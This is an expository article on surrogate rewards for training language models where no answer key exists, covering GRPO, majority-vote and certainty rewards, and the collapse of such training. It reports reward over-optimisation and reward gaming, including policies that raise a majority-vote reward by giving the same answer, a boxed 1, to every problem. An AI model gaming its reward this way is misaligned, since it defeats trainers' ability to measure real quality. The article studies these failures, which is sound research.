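# Surrogate rewards for tasks without ground truth: self-consistency and expert judgement in AI research

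## What it means for a training task to have no answer key

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score called a reward for each one, and is adjusted to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a school mathematics problem, the reward can depend on whether the final number matches an answer key. An answer key is one form of ground truth, meaning an answer or outcome that settles whether an output is correct, regardless of who judges it.

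Much of the work that AI developers want from language models has no answer key. For example, there is no list of good research ideas or of correct interpretations of an ambiguous experiment. Training a model on such work requires a surrogate reward, a score that replaces the missing ground truth. The usual sources are agreement among the model's own answers and the approval of experts. Both produce errors, and the kind of error often matters more than the number. Independent errors tend to average out over many training updates, but a model can learn errors that recur in the same direction across prompts or judges.

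### From a score to a changed model

The reason lies in how training uses the score. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a prompt and sample a group of rollouts (complete outputs) from the policy, which is the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score every rollout. This gives a list of rewards r = (r₁, …, r_G), where G is the size of the group.
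3. Convert each reward into an advantage, which compares the rollout with the others for the same prompt.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage become more probable and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less probable.

The formula for the third step is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) is the average reward in the group and std(r) its standard deviation. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching: the algorithm clips the size of each update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

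Suppose two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

A surrogate reward affects training only through differences within the group. If a judge adds ten points to every rollout, the advantages don't change, so uniform leniency does no harm. Adding ten points only to confident-sounding rollouts can do harm, because it favors them over other rollouts in the same group. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the prompt contributes no update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, with groups of eight, the hardest prompts yielded a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

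Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a larger advantage than a common one. If only one rollout in eight earns a 1, its advantage is about +2.65; if four do, each gets +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a difficulty bias, and the Dr. GRPO variant leaves the division out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight GRPO puts on a small improvement at a prompt with success rate p as 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at a success rate of one half and about 4.6 at 5%. With an answer key, this only changes how much emphasis each prompt gets, but if a fallible judge mistakenly gives a high score to a single rollout in the group, training reinforces that rollout unusually strongly.

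The formula has no term for truth, so a reward of 1 produces the same update whether it comes from a proof checker or from a reviewer who overrated the output.

### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute by checking the model's output. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such scores. Its reward function gives a fixed value α if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise.

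*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how developers divided tasks in practice. For some mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases supplied the feedback. Where the known answer was free text, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) judged whether the response matched it. For creative writing and other questions without a definitive answer, the reward model scored the response directly, with no known answer for comparison. In his practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes the divide as one between a learned judge and a program.

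Even a reliable check measures only part of what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. For example, code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose reasoning results did much to popularise RLVR, acknowledges this limit. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, its developers had people write supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They left open how to scale it further on such tasks.

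### Four ways for the answer to be missing

"No ground truth" can describe quite different situations, and a surrogate that suits one may be useless in another.

Sometimes a task has a right answer that nobody has written down. For example, a model might be trained to derive the gradient of the loss function in each of ten thousand machine learning papers. A competent graduate student could derive each one correctly, but no one has paid for all ten thousand derivations. Majority voting among the model's own samples could supply the reward, on the assumption that right answers coincide while wrong ones scatter. Hand-labelling a few hundred papers would give a gold reward, a score computed from ground truth, against which to check the vote. Another option is to create an answer key. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, proposes planting a known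 error in a published paper and asking the system to find it. Abram points out that some papers already contain real errors, and automatic scoring would mark a system down for finding one of those.

In other tasks, the answer can be obtained, but too slowly or too expensively to train on. For example, an experiment could settle whether a change to a training recipe still helps at a hundred times the compute. But reinforcement learning needs scores far faster than experiments can supply them. One pass over the roughly 144,000 questions in *DeepSeekMath*, at 64 rollouts each, takes more than nine million scores. Even much shorter delays cause problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that long evaluation times kept its developers from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, where tests exist. The natural surrogate is a forecast of the outcome by an expert or a model that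 imitates one, which the trainer can check against any outcomes that do arrive. A smaller, cheaper experiment can also serve as a surrogate.

For some alignment questions, the direct test is too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, observes that "is this a good research idea?" is hard to evaluate in isolation, but that in capabilities research the answer eventually shows up as better benchmark performance. The corresponding test in alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and watch what happens. Researchers are left with proxies that are safe to measure but may not track what they want to know.

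On other questions, reasonable experts give different answers. One that alignment researchers constantly face is whether a chatbot's reply is sycophantic, meaning that it bends towards what the user seems to want regardless of the evidence. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters scored the severity of such behaviour on a four-point scale. They gave exactly the same score only 53–55% of the time, though on sycophancy their scores were within one point of each other in 91.9% of cases. This looks like noise around a common standard, so the average of several raters' scores is a sensible surrogate for that standard. If half the raters instead held one standard and half another, the average would represent neither.

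The other candidate is a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for grading an output. It splits one contested verdict into smaller ones in the hope that experts will agree more on those, but they don't always. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labelled 48 interactions. Their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give) was 0.67 on the final verdict but only 0.46 on one component, whether the user had given a cue for the model to follow. The pilot is small, and its authors treat it as preliminary.

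The hardest case is when experts may well agree and be wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) illustrates this with the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A panel of those physicists would have had excellent inter-rater reliability. The paper's example from AI research is judging whether a body of evidence shows that the next model is safe. Ten papers may all support that conclusion but rest on the same doubtful assumption, and if the reviewers share that assumption, a larger panel will not expose it.

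More approval is therefore the wrong surrogate, and training on it may concentrate errors where reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives. One is to break the judgement into parts that people judge better. The other is to train on a related task that does have an answer key and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, if the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the training task might be to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues add that this substitute can be no better than the evaluations it draws on.

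### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Success on a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Tasks towards the fuzzy end lack clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. The unlabelled gradient and the expensive scaling experiment are both crisp by this standard. Their answers are unavailable during training, but more money or time would supply them. Sycophancy is a fuzzier case, because it has no agreed definition and more money or time would not produce one.

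Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could write down exact criteria for whether a photograph contains a bus, but almost anyone can judge this reliably. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. *benchmarking real work*, a proposal for collecting realistic software tasks, distinguishes fuzzy tasks whose goal is unclear from those whose goal is clear but whose achievement is hard to check. It argues that benchmarks undersample both kinds because they leave out tasks that are hard to grade. Scores on crisp tasks are therefore an unreliable guide to performance on fuzzy ones.

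### A plan for a sycophancy experiment

Real tasks tend to mix all of this. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to read an alignment research proposal and write a 1,000-word plan for the best initial experiment. Suppose one proposal includes the claim that a new training method reduces sycophancy, and the model must plan a test of it. What could we check in the plan to assign a reward?

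| Part of the plan | What would settle it | Available during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run, and do the named datasets exist? | Running the code, looking up the datasets | Yes, within minutes |
| Is the sample large enough to detect the predicted effect? | A statistical power calculation | The answer exists, but somebody must work it out for each plan |
| Will the method reduce sycophancy by the predicted amount? | Training a model and measuring it | Only after the experiment |
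| Does a given reply count as sycophantic? | Trained raters, who partly disagree | As a spread of opinions |
| Is this the right experiment? | Nothing independent of a judge | No |

The last row matters most, and a plan can fail it while passing every row above. A natural design would follow *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), which inserts a user's suggested answer into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, counts how often the model picks it, and uses unmodified MMLU to check that the model has not become less capable. The code would run and produce a clear numerical result.

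Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. They separately measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user merely pushes back (unsupported yielding) and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given real evidence (rational updating). On a fact-verification dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure cut unsupported yielding by 32.9 percentage points. It also cut rational updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on whether the evidence was presented as the user's own claim or as a neutral note. If they had measured only yielding, the training would have looked successful.

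The ordinary capability check would have given only a faint warning in that run, where plain accuracy fell by 7.1 points. In another run, with Gemma-3-4B on questions about obscure entities, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, while yielding fell by 41.6 and updating on evidence from the user fell by 15.7. The damage is not universal, since Llama-3.1 improved on both behaviours on the same obscure-entity questions. Ma and colleagues tested preference training, supervised fine-tuning and activation steering rather than consistency training, so their results do not establish that consistency training causes the same damage, but they show that a reviewer cannot tell from a tidy plan whether the missing measurement matters.

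Some experts would have asked for it. A few months earlier, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) had defined resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence as separate properties in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. So a reward based on expert approval would have depended on which experts were asked. Quiz questions also leave out some kinds of sycophancy, such as gushing over a mediocre business plan. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) stresses that such sycophancy has no right answer to violate. Whether an initial experiment should cover it too is entirely a matter of research judgement.

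### Over-optimisation and the performance gap recovered

Suppose the trainer uses expert approval of such plans as a surrogate reward. The plans probably improve at first, since approval and quality overlap. Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the surrogate reward while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that optimising hard for a measure makes it a worse measure.

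To measure how optimising against a surrogate affects the true reward, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the gold reward. The researchers trained proxy reward models of various sizes to imitate this model, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked both scores. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, flattened and then declined. The shape of this curve varied smoothly with proxy size, which made the peak score predictable. Outside such an experiment, the trainer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising while the true reward declines.

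Using a program as the judge does not guarantee that a higher reward means higher accuracy. Verma, whose book covers only rewards computed by programs, reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

To compare surrogates, researchers need to know how much of the possible improvement each one delivers. Ye and Benton use the performance gap recovered (PGR), which they take from earlier work on training strong models with weak supervision:

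PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is the score before training, and the ceiling is the best achievable score. If the baseline is 50, the ceiling is 80, and a surrogate-trained model scores 65, the PGR is (65 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.5. A model that scored 45 would have a PGR of about −0.17.

PGR does not show the size of the gap. When Ye and Benton trained directly against a weak judge model, stopping once the expert's score began to drop, they recovered 39% of the gap on experiment plans and 8% on short stories. The gaps were 18 and 39 points, so the gains were about 7 and 3 points. A PGR also depends on its ceiling, which for the experiment plans was the score reached by training directly on the expert's grades. The expert was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than a human. A PGR of 1 would therefore mean that training on the surrogate had worked as well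 as training on that model's grades, and the trained model would still share the expert's mistakes if, for example, the expert approved of sycophancy experiments that measure only yielding.

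## Building a reward from agreement among a model's own answers

For a task like the ten thousand unlabelled gradient derivations, the trainer can sample many answers to each question and reward those that match the most common one. This majority-vote reward requires neither an expert nor an answer key.

### From choosing answers to training on them

Voting began as a way to get better answers out of a finished model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning, sampled many solutions per question, and returned the most frequent final answer. They called this self-consistency. If a₁, …, aₘ are the final answers of m samples, the method returns

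â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. In other words, count the votes for each answer and take the largest count.

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four entrees at $20 each and a 20% tip. One sampled solution multiplies the $90 subtotal by 1.2, another calculates the $18 tip and adds it, and both reach $108. A third solution omits the appetizer and gets $96, so $108 wins the vote.

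On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 sampled answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. But voting can't help if the model never produces the right answer. The smaller UL2-20B scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

Voting at this scale means generating 40 solutions every time someone asks a question. Huang and colleagues tried to train the model to be more accurate instead. They sampled 32 solutions per training question and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached the majority answer, without checking whether that answer was right. GSM8K accuracy, measured with voting both before and after fine-tuning, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Wrong majorities did limited damage because they tended to be small and so added few solutions to the training data.

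This kind of fine-tuning computes the labels once and discards the solutions that lost the vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced it with reinforcement learning, which uses the losing solutions too. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because they trained on the test questions themselves while withholding the answers. The procedure for each question is:

1. Sample N solutions from the current policy.
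2. Extract the final answer from each solution.
3. Take the most frequent answer as the label.
4. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
5. Compute the advantages and update the policy, for example with GRPO.

When the same question comes up again, the samples come from the updated policy, so the label can change. Step 2 needs some care because an extractor that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers splits the vote. The vote can also split when the answer is a gradient with several equivalent forms.

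### An example with eight samples

Suppose the policy produces eight solutions to a question. Four end in 12, two in 15, one in 9 and one in 20. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, so four solutions earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, which gives an advantage of +1 to the solutions ending in 12 and −1 to the rest.

Now suppose the right answer is 15. A gold reward would give 1 to two solutions and 0 to the other six. This is the same split as in the earlier GRPO example, so the advantages are the same.

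| Final answer | Samples | Advantage under the majority vote | Advantage under the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 20 | 1 | −1 | −0.58 |

The vote makes both correct solutions less likely, when their probability should have increased the most, and makes the popular mistake more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer can increase its share of the vote over the following rounds.

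If the right answer had been 12, the vote would have produced the same advantages as an answer key. So the method's value depends on how often the majority is right.

### Why a vote can beat a single answer

The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 15 samples, the majority is right if at least eight of them are:

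P(majority right) = Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. If p is 0.6, this comes to about 0.79. If p is 0.4, it comes to about 0.21. With 101 samples, the figures are about 0.98 and 0.02. Voting therefore amplifies whichever way the model already leans.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, because it only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. This is easier when the mistakes are spread across many answers.

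The weak point is independence. The samples for a single question are independent in the narrow sense that the sampler draws each one without reference to the others, but they all come from the same weights. If the model has learned a wrong rule for differentiating through a normalisation layer, most of its derivations will contain the same mistake, and p on those questions will be well below one half.

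Majority voting can lower accuracy even when a model's average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its two-answer questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. If it were right 60% of the time on every question, a 15-sample vote would raise its accuracy to 79%. But here the vote is almost always right on the first half and right only 5% of the time on the second, for a total of about 52.5%, which is lower than the 60% from taking a single answer.

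Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error. For a question with two possible answers, the probability that the vote is wrong is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's most probable answer, which is bad luck in the draw. They show that

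V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

where m is the number of samples. The bound is loose for small samples (at 15 samples and p = 0.6 it gives 0.74, while the true value is 0.21), but it shrinks exponentially as m grows. B doesn't depend on m at all. More samples average out the independent errors and leave the shared ones in place. Nor can the trainer generally detect a shared error from the votes, because a unanimous wrong answer looks just like a unanimous right one.

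Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, measured how often the majority answer was wrong. They collected 1,493 cases from three small models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with 32 samples per question. The majority was wrong in about 25% of cases, and much more often when fewer samples agreed. When at least half agreed, it was wrong in 41 of 916 cases (4.5%). When fewer than half agreed, it was wrong in 338 of 577 (59%).

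These rates depend on the tasks. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority. A trainer can estimate the rate by labelling a small sample of questions by hand. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest comparing the accuracy of the majority answer with that of a single sampled answer on those questions, since the gap is what a model can learn from their consensus-based method.

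### How many samples, and how to count them

More samples make the label steadier but take more computation to generate. Zuo and colleagues vote over 64 solutions but train on only 32 of them, which saves computation in the update while keeping the larger vote. Gkountouras and colleagues tested different sample counts for CANON, a related method in which a copy of the model receives a majority solution and guides training token by token. Its gains grew up to 32 samples and levelled off at 64. Four samples gave two thirds of the gain, though this may not carry over to a method that uses the vote as a reward.

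The trainer must also decide whether to use a hard vote, in which the winner takes all. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a hard vote throws away everything about the answers except which one came first. An alternative is the agreement fraction, which rewards each solution by the share of samples that gave the same answer:

rᵢ = (number of samples with answer aᵢ) / N

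In the example, the solutions ending in 12 earn 0.5, those ending in 15 earn 0.25, and the other two earn 0.125 each. The advantages are about +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. The right answer still loses probability, but less than under the hard vote. If the sample that answered 9 had answered 15 instead, 12 would have led by four votes to three. The hard vote would still give each 15 an advantage of −1, while the agreement fraction would give it only −0.26.

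When the majority is right, the hard vote has the advantage of matching the gold reward exactly, whereas the agreement fraction would still give a common mistake a higher reward than a rare one.

A third option is to reward the most common answer only when it has a large share of the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak. The error rates above support it, but a strict threshold excludes many questions the model could learn from. With CANON, accuracy rose by 21.5 points on questions where the most common answer was correct but had less than half the votes, compared with 4.3 points where it was correct and had at least half. When Gkountouras and colleagues restricted CANON to answers with at least half the votes, its final score on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, dropped from 76.5% to 72.1%.

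In a direct comparison, the counting rule made little difference. Gkountouras and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AMC problems with each method, starting from an accuracy of 66.0%. Accuracy rose to 70.3% with the hard vote, 69.6% with a method that rewards agreement by degree, and 71.0% with the strict-consensus method. There were too few problems for these differences to show which method is best.

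### Rewarding certainty instead of agreement

Instead of taking a vote, a trainer can reward the model for certainty in its output. At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a certainty reward is higher when most of that probability is on a few tokens. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions of this reward, of which two are common.

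Self-certainty: r(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

Negative entropy: r(y) = −(1/|y|) Σₜ H(πₜ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in output y, πₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. H is the entropy, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With V possible tokens, the definitions are

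KL(U ‖ π) = Σᵥ (1/V) log((1/V) / π(v))

H(π) = −Σᵥ π(v) log π(v)

If a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and gives each a probability of 0.25, self-certainty is 0 and negative entropy is −1.39, using natural logarithms. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and negative entropy to −0.17. Negative entropy can't go above 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens approach zero.

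*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty in place of the external reward when GRPO computes its advantages. This reward doesn't require extracting or comparing final answers, so it can also be computed for outputs such as essays and experiment plans. It can also differ between two solutions with the same answer. In the eight-sample example, the two solutions ending in 15 could earn the highest rewards if the model had written them with more certainty than the rest.

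Certainty may not single out the correct solutions, however. Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The model, PaLM-540B, had assigned nearly the same probability to all the solutions, which they took as a sign that it could not distinguish right from wrong ones well. Later models may do better, but a certainty reward has the same weakness as a vote, because if the model is sure of a mistake, training makes the mistake more likely. He and colleagues argue that both kinds of reward mainly strengthen preferences the model already had, and they found that performance improved early in training but later declined.

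### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL separately to four benchmarks. AIME 2024 and AMC contain competition mathematics, MATH-500 contains mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of a single sampled answer before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
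| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (without its thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but the relative figures make them look larger. The paper's headline gain of 211% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME is 27 percentage points, or about eight more of the test's 30 problems solved. The same model's 66.4% relative gain on MATH-500 is a rise from 50.6% to 84.2% when the model always picks the most probable next token.

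Some of the paper's findings suggest that the models did more than memorise their own initial votes. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark improved its scores on the others. As a smaller model trained on AMC, the accuracy of both its single answers and its 16-sample majority vote rose. Zuo and colleagues also report that trained models could exceed the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which would be impossible if training only copied the first round of labels.

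Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to stop and state its answer, rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the third, although a model limited by mathematical ability should do better on easier problems. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072-token limit. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest level, where learning to stop should help less, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

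Gkountouras and colleagues offer a harder test, because their Qwen model was already instruction-tuned and they also trained it with gold rewards on the same AMC problems. Fine-tuning on voted answers, as Huang and colleagues had done, barely changed its accuracy (66.0% to 66.5%). TTRL raised it to 70.3% in 8.1 GPU-hours. A gold-reward run of 6.4 GPU-hours reached 71.7%, and the best gold-reward run reached 79.6% in 19.2 GPU-hours. The performance gap recovered by TTRL is therefore about 0.75 against the shorter run and 0.32 against the longer one. TTRL's accuracy here was also well below the 83.1% that the original model scored by majority vote over 32 samples.

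On new problems, the difference between voting and gold rewards disappeared. Gkountouras and colleagues trained the model on a separate pool of 339 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, where it had scored 32.5% before training. It finished at 39.4% with TTRL and 39.0% with gold rewards, a negligible difference on 30 problems. The TTRL run had reached 41.4% at an earlier checkpoint, but the trainer would have needed an answer key to know to stop there.

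## Why training on agreement can collapse, and how to prevent it

The two points that TTRL lost late in its last run were a mild case of collapse. With longer training on more problems, a model rewarded for agreement can end up giving the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

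### Why a constant answer earns the maximum

The majority-vote reward for a rollout is at most 1, so the average over all prompts can't exceed 1. A policy that ignores the prompt and always answers 0 reaches this maximum, because every rollout matches the majority answer and receives 1. In the earlier example with eight samples, where four solutions ended in 12, the average was only 0.5.

A policy that answers every problem with the same number earns a reward of 1, and so does a policy that always gives the right answer. The outcome therefore depends on which is easier to learn, and repeating one number is easier than solving competition problems. Once the policy has collapsed, further training can't reverse it, because identical rewards produce no update.

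Researchers use the word "collapse" for two related states. In the first, a policy almost always gives the same answer to a particular problem, which does little harm if the answer is right. In the second, the policy gives the same answer to every problem and loses almost all its accuracy.

### Self-Rewarded Training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL, which appeared at about the same time, but in most of their runs they tested the model on different problems from the ones it trained on.

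They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 prompts per step and 32 rollouts per prompt. The vote counted only rollouts with a readable final answer. The three training sets were MATH (12,000 problems), older AIME competitions (919 problems) and DAPO (17,398 problems, mostly from a competition-training website). The test score was the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

At its best, SRT roughly doubled the starting score on all three training sets. On MATH and AIME, it peaked about as high as training with gold rewards. On DAPO, the two methods improved at a similar rate at first, but SRT peaked after about 400–600 steps, before the model had gone through all the problems once, at 75% of the final score of gold training.

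The score then fell sharply, while the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with incoherent text followed by a boxed 1. Accuracy on MATH also collapsed when training went beyond two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues explain the growing agreement with a theorem about a single prompt. They start from an objective that rewards the majority answer but charges for moving away from a reference policy:

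maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the majority-vote reward, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and a larger β makes movement more expensive. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability p before, it now has

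p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.5, the new probability is 0.73. If the trainer makes this policy the new reference and repeats the step, the probability rises to 0.88 and then to 0.95.

According to the theorem, p approaches 1. In the limit, the policy produces only solutions that end in the initial majority answer, in the same proportions as before. The theorem needs two assumptions:

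1. The vote keeps choosing the same answer throughout training. This is plausible with many samples and a clear winner.
2. Every update raises the probability of that answer.

He and colleagues tested both assumptions in experiments. They also state that the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step, but this rate applies to steps that reach the best policy. A real update goes only part of the way, and the second assumption alone would let p level off below 1, so the theorem is a more reliable guide to the direction of training than to its speed.

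This argument assumes that the reference policy is updated along with the model. If it stayed fixed at the original model, the odds of the majority answer could grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β) over the whole of training, rather than by that factor at every step. But Shafayat and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight β of 0.001, so the limit would be e^1000, which is too high to restrain the model. A penalty strong enough to stop the sharpening would also block much of the learning.

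The theorem doesn't explain the final state of the DAPO run. If every prompt kept its initial majority answer, accuracy would settle near that of the original model's majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single answer. A model that answers 1 to everything no longer gives the initial majority answer on most prompts, contrary to the first assumption. This probably happens because all prompts share the same weights, so an update that favours an answer on one prompt can favour it on others. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) saw this in a simple setting, where they trained a model to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and most of the questions ended up with the same letter.

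### The same rise and fall with five rewards

He et al. looked for a reward or setting that would avoid the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, testing the majority vote and four certainty rewards. When the majority vote was the reward, accuracy on three competition benchmarks at first matched or exceeded that of training on gold labels, then fell while the reward kept rising. They also varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

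The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority vote and self-certainty lasted longest and did not collapse within the first pass. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions too short, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a solution probability of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so the model could raise its score by repeating predictable text.

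Using one of the entropy-based rewards, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems. In 22 cases, the model grew more certain while its most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. These results fit the theorem well, but they reveal little about how problems affect one another when a model trains on thousands of them.

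### Why small training sets survive

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of different problems. He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 prompts each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed, while all of the 512-problem runs did.

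Every run used the same amount of training, so the model went through a set of 32 problems 600 times but a set of 16,384 just over once. Repetition therefore seems safer than a steady supply of new problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is because the model soon settles on an answer to each problem in a small set, after which the rewards are all equal and the updates stop. New problems keep producing disagreement, and each disagreement leads to another update towards consistency. Measurements by He and colleagues are consistent with this, as the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

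This helps explain why TTRL worked as well as it did, since it trained on benchmarks of 30 to 500 problems. He and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on a 40-problem AMC benchmark. The safe size surely depends on the model and the problems, but ten thousand unlabelled gradient derivations would be well above any size that was safe in these experiments.

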